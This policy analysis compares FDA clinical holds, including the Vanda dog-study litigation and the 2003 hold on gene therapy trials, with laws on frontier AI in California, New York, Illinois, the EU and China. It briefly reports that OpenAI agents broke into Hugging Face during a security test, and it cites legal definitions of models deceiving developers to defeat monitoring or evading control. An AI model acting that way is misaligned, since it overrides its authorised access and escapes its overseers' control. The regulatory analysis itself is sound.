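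Critics accuse the FDA of using holds to gain time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers may begin a round of questions on the 29th day after an IND arrives, and that some trials never come off hold, even after several more rounds. Guthrie and Eshoo raised a similar concern in their letter. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, blamed the high number of holds on a growing workload, inexperienced sponsors and applications that lacked important information. Both explanations are plausible, since an overworked reviewer with an incomplete file and one day left has little choice but to order a hold.

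The threat of a hold also affects companies that never receive one. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, the acting director of the biologics centre, writes that fear of holds routinely leads sponsors to submit too much data, causing unnecessary delays. He adds that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a pilot programme in which research institutions would help sponsors prepare their applications, partly to reduce the need for holds.

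### Appeals inside the FDA and in court

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, through the agency's ombudsman or its formal dispute resolution procedure. More senior officials can then examine the science themselves and lift the hold if they disagree with the division that imposed it.

A sponsor can also sue. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug or withdraws an approval, the statute lets the company go directly to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but that provision does not mention clinical holds. A sponsor challenging a hold has instead gone to a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies. The judge decides whether the FDA looked at the relevant evidence and rationally explained its decision, not whether the trial is safe.

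### Vanda's lawsuit over a dog study

A lawsuit by Vanda Pharmaceuticals tested how much a court would demand of the FDA. Vanda was developing tradipitant for gastroparesis, a chronic stomach disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. According to the court's opinion, published by FindLaw as *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc., et al. v. Food and Drug Administration, et al*, the FDA allowed a four-week trial in 2016, which Vanda supported with studies lasting six months in rats and three months in dogs. In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend the trial by 12 months. The FDA refused to allow more than three months in total without a nine-month study in a non-rodent animal, which in practice meant dogs. Vanda objected on ethical grounds because the study would require killing the dogs. On 19 December 2018, after further proposals from Vanda, the FDA imposed a partial hold on the 12-month trial.

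Vanda sued in February 2019, arguing that the FDA had never found that tradipitant posed an unreasonable risk and had treated a non-binding guidance document as law (Vanda, 2019). The guidance recommends nine-month animal studies before long trials in people, but the FDA had described these studies in its hold letter as "required" under the guidance.

Just over a week after Vanda sued, the FDA asked the court to send the decision back so that it could explain itself properly. *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* (Koblitz, 2019) reported that Vanda agreed but wanted the court to lift the hold in the meantime. The court granted the FDA's request in March, and the hold remained. The agency then wrote a much longer justification. It cited signs of toxicity in the three-month dog studies and concluded that it needed to know whether the toxicity worsened with longer use. It also gave scientific reasons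 for treating nine months as the minimum.

In January 2020 the court ruled for the FDA. It accepted the new justification because it expanded on concerns that officials had recorded before the lawsuit. It also found that the hold did not depend on the guidance, since the FDA had cited the regulation on insufficient information. Vanda had complained that the FDA made no finding of unreasonable risk, but the statute allows a hold for reasons established by regulation, so the FDA could stop the longer trial without concluding that tradipitant was dangerous.

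Vanda also argued that the FDA had failed to show that studies in dogs predict harm in people. The court replied that Congress had already assumed animal tests are relevant when it allowed the FDA to require them, so Vanda was objecting to the law. The court also said it was "at the apex of its deference" to the FDA when reviewing the scientific evidence. It therefore found only that the FDA had acted reasonably in demanding another dog study, not that the study was necessary.

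Vanda's procedural objections also failed. The company said the FDA had added new studies to support its position without considering the company's new evidence. The court answered that the agency may impose a hold at any time without first hearing the sponsor's case. Vanda could have submitted its evidence in a written request to lift the hold and received a decision within 30 days, but chose not to.

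Vanda did not appeal the hold. In 2021 it asked for "fast track" status, which gives companies more help from the FDA and quicker review of drugs for serious conditions with unmet needs. The FDA refused, largely because the hold had prevented Vanda from collecting the long-term data needed to show that tradipitant could treat a chronic condition. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA* (Edwards, 2024). The judges noted that Vanda could have run the animal study or applied on the basis of short-term relief, as the FDA had suggested. By then the agency had also declined to approve the drug for gastroparesis in its current form, for lack of substantial evidence that it worked.

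Vanda had more success inside the FDA. A separate partial hold limited a trial of tradipitant for motion sickness to 90 doses. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*, the company used formal dispute resolution, and leaders of the drug centre reviewed the hold again under a cooperation framework that Vanda and the FDA had agreed in October 2025. They accepted that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction to particular events and not a chronic condition, so a further six-month dog study was unnecessary, and the FDA lifted the hold. The case shows that senior officials can accept a scientific argument that a court would probably leave to the agency, although the facts differed from those in the gastroparesis case, where an internal appeal might not have succeeded.

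### Why sponsors seldom sue

For most sponsors, doing what the FDA asks is cheaper than fighting it. FDA Law Blog's *Vanda Has A Bone to Pick with FDA* (2019) called Vanda's lawsuit drastic and noted that a dog study, although expensive, probably costs less than prolonged litigation. Vanda also could not run the longer trial during the dispute. Delay is particularly hard on small biotechnology firms, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). Even a sponsor with a good legal argument may gain little, because a court can send the decision back to the FDA, which can reach the same result with better reasons.

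A sponsor needs the FDA's eventual approval, which discourages it from suing the agency as well as from defying it. The FDA will also review the sponsor's later trials and decide whether the drug qualifies for faster review. Many FDA decisions involve scientific judgement, so a company may prefer not to take the agency to court before it makes them, even if the FDA does not retaliate against companies that sue.

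Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, did sue the FDA in November 2019 over holds on a treatment for two eye diseases, complaining that the agency had given no advance warning and no reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet, though the timing alone does not show that the lawsuit was the reason. The company later depended on the FDA's judgement again. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* reports that in January 2026 the agency put two of the company's other gene therapies on hold after one trial participant developed a brain tumour. The participant had received only one of the two treatments, and the FDA was due to decide soon whether to approve the other.

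## How does a hold on one trial become a hold on a whole modality?

Neither the drug statute nor the trial regulations provide for a single order against a class of products, so a class-wide hold consists of separate orders. In January 2003 officials decided which features of the French trial were dangerous, identified the American trials that shared those features, and stopped all of those trials on the same day.

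### An order for each sponsor

The hold provision in the U.S. Code applies to "the sponsor of an investigation", and the finding of unreasonable risk concerns the drug in that trial and the people taking it. Under federal regulations and the FDA's current guidance, the widest hold covers every trial under one investigational new drug application (IND).

However, the FDA can issue many holds for the same reason. It can base a hold on information from outside the sponsor's own trial. A case of leukaemia in a Paris trial can justify a hold on a trial in Memphis if the two treatments are similar enough. Some grounds for a hold require officials to look at other companies' products. For example, the FDA may stop a trial that is not "adequate and well-controlled" if another drug for the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

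The FDA's 2003 action appears to have been a set of holds on individual trials, although the agency's public statements made it sound like a single measure. In the announcement that Third World Network reprinted, the FDA said it had placed on hold "all active gene therapy trials" of the relevant kind. But when Philip Noguchi, the FDA's head of gene therapy, described the action to the NIH committee a month later, he counted individual trials. In the announcement, the FDA cited no special power over classes of treatment and did not identify the regulatory ground for the holds. One likely ground is missing or outdated risk information, because the FDA said some trials might continue once their sponsors had updated them to reflect the French cases.

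A class-wide hold is a set of separate holds, so each sponsor can argue that its own trial is different, and the FDA can lift the holds one at a time. The existing holds do not automatically cover a company that files an IND later, so the FDA would have to place a new hold on that company's trial.

In return, the FDA can act without writing a new regulation or going to court, and it can find the sponsors in its IND files. An official who wanted to pause a class of AI systems would first have to find out who was building them.

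### The first case in Paris

The French trial treated X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), an inherited disease that leaves babies without the white blood cells they need to fight infection. Untreated, they die in their first year. The usual treatment is a transplant of stem cells from a donor. According to the NIH committee's minutes from December 2002, 80–90% of children survived a transplant from a fully matched donor, but only about 60% survived one from a half-matched donor. Some survivors still had weak immune systems.

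Alain Fischer's team at the Necker Hospital in Paris took stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a retroviral vector to add a working copy of the defective gene, and returned the cells to the child. Nine of the 11 children developed working immune systems, which many researchers regarded as gene therapy's first clear success.

In August 2002 one of the nine developed an illness resembling leukaemia. He had received the treatment almost three years earlier, at one month old. The vector had inserted itself into and switched on LMO-2, a gene that can contribute to leukaemia when it is too active. Scientists knew this was possible in theory but had never seen it in a patient. Other factors may also have contributed, since two of the boy's relatives had had childhood cancers and he had recently had chickenpox.

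The FDA looked for the American studies most like the French one and put three on hold. All three tested treatments for forms of severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), so at this stage the FDA was defining the class by disease as well as technique.

On 10 October the agency consulted an outside panel, the Biological Response Modifiers Advisory Committee, which advised that the trials should proceed. Wilson and Simek (2002) summarised the discussion for the FDA in *FDA's Biological Response Advisory Committee*. The panel noted that many cancer treatments can cause a second cancer and that doctors still use them. It wanted consent forms to tell families that the gene therapy had caused the leukaemia, without softening this by mentioning other possible factors. It rejected mapping where the vector had landed in every batch of cells before doctors used it, because this was not technically possible.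 It strongly recommended testing patients' samples every three to six months after treatment for signs that the descendants of a single modified cell were taking over.

The FDA then asked for new consent forms in every trial with a retroviral vector. It also asked trials that modified stem cells for plans to monitor patients' cells, because stem cells live a long time and can multiply many times. The agency was already treating stem-cell trials as a separate group three months before the class-wide hold, although the only extra step it asked for was closer monitoring.

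### The second case

Fischer told the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a German regulator, about a second case on Friday 20 December 2002, according to the institute's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France Interferes With Continuation* (2003). Science (2003) reports that the news reached the FDA the same day. The three American trials had not restarted. Because the FDA had no authority over the French trial, it depended on Fischer's willingness to share what he knew. He asked colleagues abroad to keep the news confidential until he had spoken to the families of the children in the trial.

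The German regulator told the leaders of similar German trials within a day. The FDA took 25 days to announce its wider hold. Until then, the three trials most like the French one remained on hold, but the FDA had not ordered the others to stop. Noguchi told the New York Times that the agency knew the impact of a wider hold and wanted to evaluate the risks and benefits thoroughly first (Pollack, 2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*).

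The second child was treated at three months old and also fell ill almost three years later. The vector had inserted about 3,000 DNA letters from LMO-2 in his leukaemia cells. Christof von Kalle, who analysed the children's cells, estimated that only about one insertion in 100,000 would fall close enough to activate that gene. But each child had received millions of modified cells, so some could have received 500 to 1,000 with an insertion that close.

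The first case might have been an accident in an unusually susceptible child, but a second case involving the same gene was much harder to explain that way. Diane Wara, a member of the NIH committee, said its members could no longer treat the first case as random, as they had in December. The committee concluded on 10 February that the gene transfer was a cause of both leukaemias and that the danger was inherent in the French study.

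The FDA acted before scientists had established this publicly. In mid-January, Noguchi told Science that officials were still trying to learn whether the second case was a coincidence. He also said there was "no evidence" that people in the 27 newly suspended American trials were at risk. Donald Kohn, who was running two of the affected trials, told Pollack that researchers had used the technique on more than 100 American patients, in perhaps 40 or 50 trials, without any complication resembling cancer.

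The absence of leukaemia in American patients was weak evidence that the American trials were safe. Most of the earlier trials had little or no success, and a vector that fails to get into a patient's cells cannot switch on a cancer gene. Wilson and Simek list this among the points the panel made in October and conclude that previous trials were not useful for assessing the risk. The French treatment worked much better, so the danger was more likely to show up there. The FDA therefore had good reason not to wait for a case in the United States.

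### Counting the trials

On 14 January 2003, the FDA suspended 27 gene therapy trials, which according to Pollack involved several hundred patients. It had already stopped three the previous September, so reports of the action give either 27 or 30 trials. The 30 made up about 15% of the roughly 200 gene therapy trials under way in the United States, and half of the 60 that used retroviruses.

### How the FDA chose the boundary

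The January hold depended only on the vector and the type of cell, so the FDA also stopped trials for AIDS and cancer.

Retroviruses insert genes permanently into a cell's DNA, and the cell passes them on whenever it divides. This makes retroviruses useful for treating inherited disease, which needs a lasting change, but it also makes an insertion in the wrong place permanent. The danger is greater in blood stem cells because they keep dividing, and leukaemia is the uncontrolled growth of blood cells.

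The other 30 retroviral trials could continue because researchers were putting genes into different cells. Some 140 trials that used other methods could also continue. Introgen, a company using another method, was testing a cancer treatment based on an adenovirus, which does not normally insert its genes into the patient's DNA. James Merritt, the company's chief medical officer, told BioWorld that the product stayed in the body only briefly and that Introgen's tests had found that it did not insert itself into cells' DNA. Merritt had an interest in distinguishing his product from the French one, but the difference he described was relevant to how the children became ill.

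The FDA could have drawn the boundary elsewhere, because researchers had several explanations for the leukaemias:

- The added gene helps immune cells grow, so it might have given cells with a dangerous insertion an extra advantage. In that case only trials with this gene needed to stop.
- Both children were very young when they received the treatment. Jennifer Puck, who led one of the American teams, suggested to Science that age might be important, in which case it might have been enough to exclude young babies.
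- Kohn suggested that researchers had become better at getting genes into cells. The risk would then be greatest in the newest and most effective trials, whatever disease they treated.

Insertion near LMO-2 was probably not enough to cause leukaemia by itself. Von Kalle's team had found such insertions in a third child who showed no sign of abnormal cell growth. The FDA did not know what else was necessary, so it chose which trials to put on hold by two features that the French trial shared with many others and that it could check from its files. These trials included the suspect ones under any of the three explanations, but also some that may have been safe.

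Later evidence did not settle whether the class was too wide. NIH's *RAC minutes* (June 2003) describe an American Society of Gene Therapy committee's review of earlier animal and human studies of retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. The committee found no insertions near LMO-2 or other cancer genes. But the animals usually did not have the disease, and the added genes did not help their cells grow. In most studies, researchers had not kept the animals alive long enough for a leukaemia like the French ones to appear.

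Other authorities defined the dangerous class differently:

| Authority and date | Trials covered | Force |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, September 2002 | The three American SCID trials most like the French one | Binding hold |
| German authorities, September 2002 | All trials using cells modified with retroviruses | Recommendation |
| FDA, January 2003 | Retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, for any disease | Binding holds |
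| NIH, January 2003 | Retroviral vectors in blood cells of any type | Request to investigators |
| NIH committee, February 2003 | X-SCID trials, which should generally take only patients without a suitable donor or whose transplant had failed | Recommendation, which the NIH then adopted as policy |

### A request that went further than the order

On the day of the FDA's order, the NIH urged researchers by letter to stop enrolling and treating patients in trials that put retroviral vectors into any blood cells. This included mature cells, which the FDA's holds did not cover. Theodore Friedmann, who chaired the NIH committee, explained that when the NIH wrote the letter, nobody had established whether the leukaemia began in a stem cell. Another official called the letter a "placeholder" until the committee could meet.

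The NIH could only recommend a halt, whereas the FDA could order one, as BioWorld (2003) noted. Still, the letter stopped some work. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania told the NIH committee that he had suspended an HIV trial after receiving it. His trial used mature T cells, and researchers had followed patients with such cells for hundreds of years in total without a case of leukaemia. At the National Cancer Institute, an ethics board postponed its review of a proposed trial with mature immune cells.

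Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher at the institute, warned the committee that ethics boards often treated its recommendations as requirements. His trial was for people with advanced melanoma, who typically lived less than a year. A leukaemia that took three years to develop was a much smaller concern for them than for a baby who might otherwise live for decades. A restriction based only on the technique applies equally to both groups of patients.

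The FDA dealt with this by allowing exceptions. It offered to consider requests to continue trials for fatal or life-threatening conditions with no viable alternative treatment, provided that sponsors warned and monitored patients. Noguchi also told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by Third World Network, that the agency might lift some holds early if stopping a study was more likely to harm patients.

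On 10 February the NIH committee chose a narrower boundary, voting 10 to 0 for a statement that there was not enough evidence to stop retroviral trials for conditions other than X-SCID. The vote did not release any trial from the FDA's holds. On 28 February the FDA's advisers agreed that the 27 trials could proceed case by case, according to Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis*. Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy* reports a vote of 19 to 1 for resuming trials where patients had no acceptable alternative.

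### When the problem is the institution

A serious injury in one trial does not always lead the FDA to stop other trials that use the same technique. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after researchers gave him an adenoviral vector. They stopped the trial immediately, and the FDA later put other trials at the university's gene therapy institute on hold.

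The FDA criticized how the institute had run its research. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the institute had not properly documented some patients' consent and did not report the deaths of two monkeys in a similar study until almost a year after that study ended. It had also failed to halt the human trial and notify the FDA immediately when two earlier patients had severe toxic reactions. An FDA spokeswoman said the trials would resume only when the institute could show that it would oversee them properly.

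Introgen was using adenoviral vectors at the time, and Merritt told BioWorld that its trials continued because the company had good safety data. The FDA had evidence of bad management at one institution, so it made sense to stop that institution's trials and let a competitor carry on. In the French case the danger came from the treatment itself. Fischer's team had reported its results promptly and openly, and another careful team using the same method might have had the same problem.

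### Trials and laboratories outside the hold

The FDA's decision did not bind other countries, and their regulators responded in different ways. When the first case became public, Adrian Thrasher's X-SCID trial in London was the only one of its kind that did not pause. Science reported in January that the trial had suspended treatment, but by June NIH was saying it had continued to enrol children and had seen no similar cases. Italy was reviewing its holds one by one. Japan kept all its SCID trials on hold but let other gene therapy trials proceed.

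Germany first put a wider class of trials on hold than the FDA did, then considered each trial separately. After the second case, German experts looked at the patients' age and disease, the type and number of modified cells, how many copies of the vector each cell carried and how much the cells were likely to multiply. They let one trial continue with a new consent form. An HIV trial had to tighten its rules on which patients could join, and a rheumatoid arthritis trial had to change its plan. A trial for chronic granulomatous disease, another inherited immune disorder, stayed on hold.

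Patients can also travel for treatment. Ricardo Sorensen of Louisiana State University told the NIH committee that the second French child was attending his clinic. If a trial is suspended in the United States, an American family may find a similar one open abroad.

Under the current eCFR rules, an American company can also export an experimental drug for a foreign trial without an IND. For shipments to Canada, Japan, the European Union and several other places, it must comply with the destination's laws and certain American export conditions. To send a drug elsewhere, it generally has to certify, among other things, that the trial will meet recognised ethical and scientific standards and that the drug is not an imminent hazard to public health. A hold on an American trial is not among the events that end permission to export, although the danger behind the hold might prevent the company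 from meeting these conditions.

The FDA can accept the results of a foreign trial as evidence for approval, even if the trial had no IND. The researchers must have followed good clinical practice, which includes independent ethical review, and the FDA must be able to inspect the site if necessary. A company whose American trial is on hold may be able to continue its research abroad and use the results to seek FDA approval.

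The FDA has narrow power over laboratory research. It can end a supplier's permission to ship an unapproved drug for animal or test-tube experiments if it finds the research unsafe or "otherwise contrary to the public interest". It must first invite the supplier to correct the problem and, if that fails, offer a hearing. Of the powers in the trial regulations, this comes closest to a halt on development before anyone takes a drug. But it only stops shipments, so it would do little to stop a laboratory that makes its own vectors.

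Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the FDA has stopped every trial in a class. The agency does not disclose that an IND exists unless that is already public, and its 2003 announcement described the type of trial without naming any of the 27. Gene therapy was unusually open because the NIH published its own list of trials, which had 569 on file by June 2003.

Even a complete search of the FDA's files would miss a clinic that had never submitted an IND. Some clinics argue that they sell a medical procedure and not a drug, and the FDA has no trial to put on hold while it disputes the claim in court.

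## Does any law require permission before a frontier model is trained or released?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a frontier model. China requires a security assessment and a filing for some AI services open to the public, but its rules exempt research and development. From 1 January 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement about the company, but no official has to approve the statement.

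### Federal law in the United States

Congress has passed no law that requires developers to register, report a training run or wait for approval, although several pending bills would. The federal government used other powers when it restricted particular models in 2026.

For a time, federal policy required notice of training. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report any current or planned training run using more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of safety tests and how they protected the model weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Officials would have learned from the reports who was training large models, much as the FDA learns from IND files who is testing drugs, but the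 order gave them no power to refuse a run.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting computation from the first run to later stages. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

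A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is capable of such harm and what precautions the developer takes. The developer sets its own thresholds, and no official can reject them.

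A company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so it could not lawfully ignore a promise in the framework to stop training any model that reached a certain level of danger. But it may rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore remove the promise without anyone's consent.

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. State officials have no equivalent of the FDA's 30-day review, and they may first see the report when the public does, after the model is already available.

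Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so it can use a new model internally without publishing a report. Its framework must still cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These confidential summaries could alert officials to a danger, but the act does not let the office order the company to stop using the model.

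Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is therefore debatable whether developers must report an event like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

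SB 53's reporting duty also covers only a developer's own models. Developers don't have to report other people's findings, as drug sponsors do, so the Office of Emergency Services would have to notice for itself that incidents at several companies had a common cause.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. One such fine is small compared with the cost of building a leading model. Smaller developers that pass the compute threshold must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

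SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk can ask a court for an immediate order against the company. The act has no similar provision for stopping the activity the employee reported.

California can still use other laws. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the company's practices were a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Unlike the FDA, Bonta has to persuade a judge before he can force a change.

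### The shutdown rule that California rejected

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed protection against theft of the model, a written safety protocol and the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies that other people controlled, so the rule would not have helped with published weights.

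The developer would have described in its protocol when it would carry out a shutdown. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, but it allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction against a developer that broke the rules. It also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. A court might then have been able to order a shutdown through either the developer or the cluster's operator.

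SB 1047 would also have banned a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban would have covered internal use too, except for training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law, so a company could have kept training such a model but could not have used it to write its software. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $300 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $30 million and $90 million.

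The bill would have been a weak check on training because developers would have been the first to judge whether their precautions were adequate, and would have begun training without applying to anyone for approval. The attorney general might have learned of a bad decision only from an auditor, a whistleblower or an accident. In his veto message, Governor Newsom instead criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

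### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and then removed it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

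Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text drops both the ban and the injunctions (New York State Senate, 2026). It also lowers the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

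Most of what remains resembles SB 53, but some terms are stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that wants to report its internal risk assessments less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it only has to tell the state in writing.

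New York's filing rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, comes closer to requiring permission before release than anything in SB 53. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the office's costs. Like the drug statute, the rule prohibits the activity unless the company meets set conditions. It also covers development, which the IND rules do not.

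But the filing contains little information about the model. It lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners, three contacts, and whatever else the office's form requires. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported information changes. The rule does not require a separate filing for each training run. It sets no waiting period and gives the office no grounds to refuse a statement because the model is dangerous.

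The rule may also miss a newcomer's first training run. It applies to large frontier developers, and the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started training one. Under a literal reading, the rule would not cover a rich company that had never built such a model until it started training one.

A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, too little to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The list of developers that the office must publish may be more useful, since it gives officials and the public a starting point for finding out who is building these systems. The office can also write regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but it would be hard to read that wording as a power to license or halt training. Another bill,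 introduced in the New York State Senate, would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and publish a framework from 1 January 2028. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The auditor reports deviations and recommends improvements, and the developer publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days. This should make false claims harder to sustain than in the other two states, which rely largely on companies' own accounts. However, an annual audit is too slow to stop a dangerous release, and the attorney general's main sanction is again a fine of up to $1 million,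 or $3 million for a later violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. That standard requires disclosure, and it may not last. President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

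### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, act through its AI Office to take a model off the market. None of the three American state laws gives a public authority this power.

The act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

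The 2024 text also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power well before a large run, so they may have to give this notice during training, or perhaps before it starts. This is the closest these laws come to requiring advance notice of a particular training run, but the provider does not have to wait for a reply.

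*Article 91* then allows the European Commission to request documents and information from a provider. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers roughly resemble the FDA's right to inspect trial records, though the FDA has a file before the trial begins.

European Commission's *Article 93* contains the power to intervene. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

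- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

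The preamble to the act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes such requests as a means of enforcing providers' obligations. Under the 2024 text, a provider that does not comply with a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, a far stronger incentive to comply than a $1 million penalty in California.

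The AI Act's 2024 timetable applied the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has since changed parts of the act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 93.

The European Commission probably cannot use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to stop a company from training a new model. The article's strongest measures concern models on the market, and a model in training is not yet on the market. The Commission says in its published answers on general-purpose models that the rules apply to providers placing such models on the EU market. The Act's 2024 text also excludes research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market.

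The act can arguably be read more widely. "Reducing systemic risk" is a broad phrase, and if a company kept training a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission might ask it to suspend that work. The duty to notify would also make little sense if the act did not cover a model until its release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly support this reading, because they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its large initial training run. But a duty to assess risks during training is much weaker than a power to forbid training, and a company could argue that its next model is a separate one that the act does not yet cover.

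It is less clear whether the rules cover internal deployment. The preamble to the 2024 text suggests that they do not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American developer that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research would have a good case that the Commission could not intervene. It could also keep a model off the European market and continue using it in the United States.

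### China and the United Kingdom

China comes closest to requiring permission for release. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translation in AGORA) apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* suggests that regulators may apply this requirement to services where the public can express views, such as forums, blogs, chat rooms and short videos.

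The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes information about the services that have filed. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025) records one such announcement, on 10 September 2025, for services filed in July and August. The filings give the regulator a record of who is offering what, similar to the FDA's IND files, but they cover products for the public rather than experiments. The authorities can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

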